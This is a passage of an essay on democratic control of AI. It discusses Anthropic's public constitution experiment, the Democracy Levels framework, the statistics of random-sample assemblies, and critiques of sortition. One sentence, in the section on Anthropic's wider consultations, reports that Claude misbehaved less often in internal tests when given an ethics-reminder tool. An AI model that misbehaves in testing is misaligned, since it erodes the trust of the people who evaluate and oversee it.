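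The public model was a research model, and Anthropic carried over only one principle from it to its product, encouraging respect for disability rights. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says Anthropic added this principle to an earlier model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but does not explain why the company chose it and left out the rest. Participants who had read that their rules would directly instruct a chatbot might have expected Anthropic to adopt more of them.

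In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the values it wants Claude to have and why. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it a description of Anthropic's intentions and the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. They credit Anthropic colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, also mentions feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no process open to the public.

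The 2023 method, in which people voted on one-line rules, is also harder to repeat with the new format. A document that sets out reasons and relies on a model's judgement doesn't split easily into separate items to vote on, so the public would probably need something closer to a citizens' assembly, with time to read the text and argue about it.

Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though still by invitation. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session led Anthropic to test a tool that lets Claude call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests. The guests can therefore influence Anthropic's research, but the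 company decides what to do with their advice. One attendee told Scientific American that everybody was keen to listen, but that it was unclear how anyone would use what they had heard.

### The Democracy Levels

The Democracy Levels are meant to show how far a process like this shifts power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues took inspiration for the scale from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the software (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2025). In the Democracy Levels, it passes from a unilateral authority, such as a company's leadership, to a democratic process. The paper's example is rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

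| Level | Role of the democratic process | Who makes the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The company asks for recommendations when it wants them, on a question it has chosen, and interprets them as it wishes. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The process writes the rules. The company must adopt them as written unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
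| L3 | Binds the company | The process writes the rules and the company cannot veto them. A procedure fixed in advance can still find them infeasible. |
| L4 | Starts automatically | An agreed event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes take place. |

A process becomes binding at L3, but L2 already constrains the company, which must state in advance how or why it might refuse the result. Each rating covers one kind of decision, so a company could be at L2 on whether to release a model and at L4 on the principles it trains the model to follow. It could also accept L3 for only two years.

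Some of Ovadya's earlier proposals fit the scale better than others. If Mark Zuckerberg promised to adopt every recommendation that won more than 70% of an assembly's vote, and could not back out, those recommendations would be at L3. The quarterly AI constitution is harder to place because it would start on a fixed schedule, as at L4, but without a promise to adopt the results it would only be advisory, as at L1. The scale has no level for a regular but non-binding process, although such a process would at least stop a company from consulting people only when it wants to.

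Ovadya and colleagues write that Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" moved from L0 to L1. Anthropic staff set their moderation criteria beforehand. The process would have reached L2 if they had also settled in advance how Anthropic would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements, including the grounds on which it could refuse a principle. The same process could have reached L3 if Anthropic had made a binding commitment to adopt the result.

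The rating also depends on the model. Anthropic trained the research model on the public constitution nearly as participants had approved it, which is more than L1 requires. For Claude, Anthropic used one principle from that constitution and was not obliged to use any.

Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews the company's content decisions, operates at two levels. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and Ovadya and colleagues rate them L4. They rate its advice on general policy L1 because Meta can decline it, and they also place Meta's Community Forums at L1. Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta, though these ratings are not flattering to the company.

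### Why a high level can be dangerous

The Oversight Board has a high level of power without being very democratic, because it was not designed to represent the public. The framework therefore also includes three groups of quality tests.

Process quality covers how well the group represents the population, how informed its members are, whether they deliberate, whether their decisions are substantial enough to act on, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Delegation covers whether the company has built the process into its operations, committed itself to the outcome, and found a technical or legal means of binding itself. Trust includes whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part, and accepts the result, and whether independent watchdogs can hold the company to its commitments.

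Ovadya and colleagues offer a "system card" for the tests, which have no pass mark. The card is a form on which an assessor answers questions under each heading and then judges how much power the process can be trusted with in that setting.

By these tests, Collective Constitutional AI was very open to inspection, because the team published its anonymised data and the code it used to build the constitution. It was fairly representative of one country, but it was weak on information and had no discussion. Some of its principles are too vague to act on, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable".

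Gaps in the public constitution matter more as the level rises. If Anthropic had promised in advance to train Claude only on that constitution, it would have had to drop its principles on medical, legal and financial advice, although participants had never discussed dropping them. An idea could be missing because voters disliked it, because it narrowly missed the cut-off, or because nobody thought of it, and the final text doesn't show which. At L1 Anthropic could fill the gaps. At L3 it would have to keep them until the next process, unless the commitment covered only certain subjects.

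### Why a company would bind itself

Ovadya and colleagues give companies several reasons to hand some decisions over to democratic processes. They argue that doing so in several critical areas costs much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under competition law, or losing market value when the public loses trust. A democratic process can also settle a controversy that has left managers deadlocked. And it can show rivals and governments that a company's intentions are good, which might ease a race in which each developer fears the others.

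The paper gives no figures for the cost comparison. The threat of regulation or a break-up only works if a company believes in it, and binding itself would not exempt the company from either. Most of these reasons also support consultation about as well as they support giving up power. If a company can win some public goodwill at L1 and keep the final say, it has little reason to go further. So far, AI companies have mostly consulted the public and kept the final say.

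The argument about controversy is stronger, and the Oversight Board fits it. Meta draws a lot of criticism for its decisions about individual posts, but being overruled on any one of them does it little harm. Handing these decisions to the board shifts some of the blame away from Meta. Meta kept control of general policy, which affects the whole business. If companies followed this pattern, they would first accept binding processes for embarrassing disputes they could lose without much harm, such as how a chatbot should discuss a divisive political issue.

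Only the argument about signalling specifically favours a binding process. Rivals learn very little from a promise that a company can withdraw at any time, so the commitment has to be hard to reverse. That requires a legal or technical mechanism that would bind the company even after a change of ownership like the one that ended Ovadya's Twitter pilot. Ovadya and colleagues list the ability to bind among their tests, but they do not describe a mechanism that would meet this one. A company that bound itself alone might also fall behind competitors that had not.

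The paper's own account of which decisions ought to be democratic raises a deeper difficulty. It finds the moral case strongest where a decision greatly harms or benefits outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, as with the safety standard a powerful model must meet before release. But when other people would bear much of the harm, a company has less to gain from a stricter standard and more to lose from a delay. Self-interest is therefore least likely to lead a company to give up power over the decisions where the public has the best claim to it, and outside pressure would probably be needed for those decisions.

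## Objections about scale and whose values count, with replies

If an AI company bound itself to an assembly's decisions, nearly everyone affected would have had no seat, and many would never have heard that the assembly was meeting. Some critics doubt that so small a group can speak for so many. Others accept that a small random sample can represent a population, but object to choosing decision-makers by lottery or to putting an AI system's values to any kind of vote.

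### Can a few hundred people speak for millions?

A hundred people are a tiny fraction of a country, but this matters less than it seems. The accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If organisers draw *n* people purely at random from an evenly split public, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

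This comes to about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 for 1,000, in Ireland and India alike.

A ten-point difference can change the result when a simple majority decides. If 55% of the public favours a proposal, a random group of 100 still has about a 13% chance of containing fewer than 50 supporters. The 70% threshold in Ovadya's Facebook example guards against a proposal passing by chance. If the public is evenly split, the chance that more than 70 of the 100 would be in favour is below 1 in 10,000. However, a proposal with 60% public support would almost always fail too.

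Small minorities are harder to protect. A group that makes up 2% of the population should have two members in an assembly of 100, but there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that it has none and a 40% chance that it has at most one. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include members of the group, but Ovadya points out that a thousand people cannot all have a meaningful conversation with each other.

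Stratified selection solves part of this. Organisers set quotas so that the assembly matches the population, which lets them reserve two places for the 2% group and removes the risk of missing it. Ovadya and colleagues imagine an assembly of 100 UK citizens who spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion, with quotas for age, gender, geography, education and home ownership. They concede that many subgroups, and people who belong to several at once, would still be unrepresented. If a tenth of the 2% group is over 70, for example, their proportional share of the assembly is a fifth of a seat.

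Quotas also cover only what organisers can measure. If people who distrust AI ignore the invitation, the assembly can match the census and still trust AI more than the public does. Some of OpenAI's grant teams had this problem with participants recruited online. And in an assembly of 100, two members of a minority can tell the others something they didn't know, but can't outvote them.

Another limit of the margin of error is that it applies only to the opinions people bring with them. Once they start talking, a persuasive member or a slanted briefing can sway the whole group, so another assembly with the same remit might reach a different conclusion. Organisers could test for this by running several assemblies in parallel, at several times the cost.

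Ovadya's general reply is that every form of democracy is an approximation, and that combining forms can make up for what each lacks. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel drawn from the population summarises the arguments on a ballot question, and voters receive the summary in their ballot guide. This fully meets the objection because the whole electorate still decides. But it requires a public vote, and AI companies don't hold votes on their models' rules. Without a vote, a few hundred well-chosen people can give a fair estimate of what the public would think after studying a broad question, but they are a poor guide to close calls and to the views of small groups.

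### Depth, reach and parascaling

A bigger group improves the estimate but leaves less room for discussion. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) calls this trade-off between depth and reach the central structural problem and thinks AI can partly solve it. AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long written responses on a disputed land-use question, which he says no local government could have managed before.

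Ovadya has similar hopes for AI interpreters and facilitators. He also suggests complementing ordinary assemblies by running collective-response systems in sequence to approximate some kinds of deliberation among very large numbers of people.

The weak point is the summary, which can lose minority views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, of whom 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summarising tool may file their concern under "community impact" or drop it. Those 200 are 2% of commenters, so a minority large enough to be sure of a place in the sample can still disappear from the report. Weinberg adds that such tools overstate agreement and tend to adopt the framing of majority-language speakers. He wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any tool that fails.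 Ovadya acknowledges "significant dangers" in using software to infer what people would have said, but thinks it may still be better than letting the agenda-setters choose everything the public votes on. That is a fair defence of using these tools to gather ideas, but not of relying on an unchecked summary to settle a decision.

Ovadya proposes parascaling to involve everyone who is still left out. Mass media show the public what he calls the "deliberative journey", in which people like themselves learn about an issue and sometimes reach conclusions they would not have expected. Organisers also collect comments from the public and give them to assembly members along with evidence from experts and stakeholders.

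There is some evidence that an assembly can inform people who took no part in it. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues tested whether a statement like those Oregon's panels write could influence voters who had not joined the deliberation. Respondents who read about the assembly and its findings knew more about the policy afterwards. However, the researchers gave them the information directly, whereas a real assembly has to compete for attention. In their UK example, Ovadya and his co-authors assume that public awareness stays low despite a communications campaign. Raising awareness of a worldwide process would be harder still, because there is no broadcaster that everyone watches.

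Even good coverage gives viewers the members' reasons but not the 60 hours that made those reasons persuasive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* claims only a modest effect for such coverage, saying that a representative group's arguments "should have some purchase" on wider opinion. Parascaling can therefore make a result easier to understand and criticise, but it doesn't turn the audience into participants or show that they consent.

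A more radical way to scale up would be to simulate the participants. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, warns against this, citing the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground. Tang says the system interviews people, builds a digital twin of each and lets the twins deliberate. Tang grants that the resulting policies were extremely good, but compares the practice to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. If deliberation is partly exercise for citizens, they lose that benefit even when a simulation correctly predicts the outcome.

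The machine relies on its participants more than that description suggests. According to Ovadya and colleagues, people write down their opinions, one language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The participants then rank and criticise the drafts themselves, and the system revises the text. But they never talk to each other or learn about the subject from the machine. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this does not count as deliberation.

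Ovadya lists simulation among the ways AI might improve democracy, so he does not rule it out. Organisers could reasonably use it to test wording before a meeting. If a simulation replaced the meeting, nobody would have changed their mind, and the wider public would have no real people whose thinking they could follow.

### Who counts, and who sets the question?

Whoever defines the population for a lottery partly decides whose values count before anyone is drawn. For a model in worldwide use, that population might be the company's customers, everybody the model affects, or all of humanity. A proportional assembly of 100 people from the whole world would have about 35 members from India and China combined, and most countries would have none. An assembly of users would leave out people without internet access and workers whose jobs the model changes but who never use it. Landemore advocates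 an assembly of humanity, which could either allot seats in proportion to population or guarantee seats to each region.

Ovadya considers whether everyone affected should have an equal voice or whether each person's voice should depend on how much the decision affects them, but he doesn't choose between these ideals. In practice, he proposes keeping decisions as local as possible and reserving global processes for matters that significantly affect everyone. This works well for biological weapons but badly for how a chatbot should discuss religion or sexuality, which some people consider a matter for each culture and others a matter of universal rights. Somebody has to decide whether such a question is local or global before assembly members are chosen by lottery, and only the top level of the Democracy Levels would leave that decision to a democratic body.

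The same problem arises with the remit. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because a company that invites input has already decided which questions it wants input on. They expect investors' interests to prevail in decisions such as how to choose and filter training data. They also want the public to decide first whether it wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the median human at every cognitive task. Farrell (2025), in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's grants. He writes that the company sought help with questions that AI laboratories find a nuisance, and avoided the questions of who decides on new releases and who gets the money.

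Ovadya has a good answer in theory. In the Ostbelgien model, named after the German-speaking part of Belgium, a small representative body chooses the most important questions and a larger one deliberates on them. The AI & Democracy Foundation also allows for civil society groups to convene a process themselves. But a company would have to agree to the Ostbelgien model, and it has even less reason to obey an assembly that outsiders convened to ask an unwelcome question.

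### What happens to a minority that strongly objects?

Votes don't record how much a result matters to each person. If 90 members mildly prefer that a chatbot write religious satire and 10 consider it deeply wrong, the proposal clears a 70% threshold. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes how established democracies make losing bearable through opposition rights, minority protections, courts, and the chance to reverse a decision later.

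Ovadya's scheme has some comparable safeguards. He says that democratic systems can include checks and balances to protect minority rights, and that assemblies could act as checks on each other. His quarterly timetable would also give the losers another hearing within months. But they could not campaign for seats in the next assembly, whose members would be strangers, and they would have no court to appeal to. Ovadya and colleagues recognise that democracy often includes human rights and the rule of law, yet none of the questions in their system card covers rights that a majority may not override. This objection stands until someone specifies those rights and who enforces them.

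In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, from a homogenising kind that imposes the majority's values on everyone. His example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every new building, so the Muslims would probably not get their mosque. He thinks a public vote on AI models' values would likewise make the models much more conservative, and wrong about some facts. He would prefer different communities to have powerful models of their own.

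Masley wants public deliberation on concentrated power, dangerous weapons and mass automation, so he does not reject democratic control of AI altogether. Ovadya and his co-authors would leave most choices to users, so the dispute is about the defaults of widely used products. The closest evidence goes somewhat against Masley's prediction, because Anthropic's model trained on public principles leaned no further right than the company's own version. But that process filtered out the most divisive statements, so it didn't test what would happen if the public voted on them.

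He also quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalled Google's attempt to set up an external ethics board. The board had nine members and no legal power to block anything. Activists objected to one member, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people, and the board collapsed within about a week. A representative assembly would by design include people with views that many of a lab's staff find offensive. A company that can't accept this isn't ready to give an assembly any power.

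### Lotteries or organised politics?

In an August 2025 paper, Farrell and his fellow political scientist Hahrie Han argue that research on how AI could improve democratic institutions concentrates too heavily on sortition and deliberation. They cite Ovadya's work as part of this research. In their view, people take part in politics as members of parties, unions, churches and movements. These groups shape what their members want and teach them to bargain. They also last, so a group that loses today has a reason to accept the result and try again.

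One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but had to make room for patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. The groups took a decade to reach agreement. Not everybody liked the outcome, but most participants could accept it, partly because they had spent so long dealing with each other.

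Farrell describes assemblies drawn by lottery using the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's idea of descriptive representation, in which a small body represents the public by resembling it. Such an assembly can report what the public might think, but the public never authorised it to decide anything and can't hold it to account after its members have gone home. He adds that this suits a company that wants legitimacy without giving up control.

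Ovadya anticipated part of this criticism in 2024, when he wrote that democracy is also a set of relationships, a negotiation among stakeholders and "an assertion of organizing power". His foundation calls deliberation one instrument among several. The Democracy Levels paper goes further and claims to be neutral between theories of democracy, on the grounds that they all describe some process for making collective decisions.

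That claim of neutrality is only partly convincing. A users' union that forced a company to negotiate would shift power away from its leadership, and the scale could register that. But the union would do badly on representing the whole population, because it exists to fight for its members. The framework also relies on outside organisations strong enough to hold companies to their promises. Assemblies don't create those organisations, so Farrell and Han are right here that organised publics come first.

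Farrell and Han's alternative also has problems. Most people affected by a global AI model don't belong to any group that could bargain over it, and a decade is a long time to wait for a rule about a product that changes every few months. Farrell and Han do see a supporting role for citizens' juries, and they expect longer-lasting assemblies to do better. A standing body like Ostbelgien's, with unions and campaign groups ready to defend its decisions, would partly address both sides' concerns.

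In *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, raises a related doubt about power. He accepts that politicians sometimes misjudge what the public wants, and that better input can then help by revealing new problems or ideas. But he argues that politicians often know what the public wants and have no incentive to act on it. More consultation will not change that, and may provide what the policy expert Sherry Arnstein called "window dressing".

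Ovadya and his co-authors would agree with Berliner about purely advisory processes, and the higher Democracy Levels are meant to move past them. But a company with no incentive to follow advice usually has no incentive to make it binding either, so Berliner's argument applies to the step from L1 to L3 as much as to L1.

### Users, governments, shareholders or experts

Others would give the decisions to somebody else entirely. Ovadya and colleagues answer several such objections, including the libertarian one that people should choose for themselves. They reply that most decisions should belong to users, except where one person's use harms others or affects society as a whole, and they note that switching between AI systems can be difficult in practice. This reply is persuasive, but they add a riskier exception for cases where what people choose differs from what they would choose on reflection.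 The paper lists limits on relationships between humans and AI as a possible subject for democratic decision. An assembly could therefore use the reflection argument to forbid an AI companion that harms nobody else and that its user sincerely wants.

Some critics would leave the matter to governments because companies have dealt so badly with the social harms they cause. The paper calls government action crucial but too slow to suffice alone, and repeats Ovadya's earlier points about national borders and politicians' self-interest. It adds that companies know their systems better and can experiment sooner, so governments could adopt the methods once they have matured. Still, only governments can compel a company that refuses, and companies might use their assemblies to hold off government action. The paper's tool for choosing a level mentions that acting early can "accelerate preferential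 regulatory outcomes", which a critic could fairly read as a way to win lighter rules.

On the shareholder-first view, society gains most when companies maximise profit. Ovadya and his co-authors reply that this is true only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which generally takes effective government action. They add that shareholder pressure is slow and blunt. The reply succeeds against the general claim, but it also shows how much their programme depends on regulators.

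They agree that lay people should not make technical decisions, but point out that choices about an AI system's goals or training data often involve values. The AI & Democracy Foundation admits that technical questions and questions of value cannot be completely separated. Setting the safety standard a model must meet before release, for example, involves both. How much risk of disaster to accept is a question of value, and the public has a strong claim to answer it. How much risk a particular model poses is a technical question on which experts may disagree widely, so whoever picks the expert witnesses can sway the result. An assembly would need a say in choosing them.

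The last objection is that democratic processes cause delay, which accelerationists fear would give undemocratic countries an advantage. Ovadya and colleagues reply that these processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones, that good rules may speed up innovation, and that governing AI democratically demonstrates the values at stake in the rivalry with those countries. The last point won't reassure anyone who expects an undemocratic country to win in the meantime. The argument for investment is stronger, because organisers can prepare for foreseeable decisions such as a model launch, as they would for Ovadya's quarterly deliberations. For emergencies, Ovadya and colleagues use the paper's own tool to recommend a lower level of democratic control, so the company would act first and the public would review its actions afterwards.
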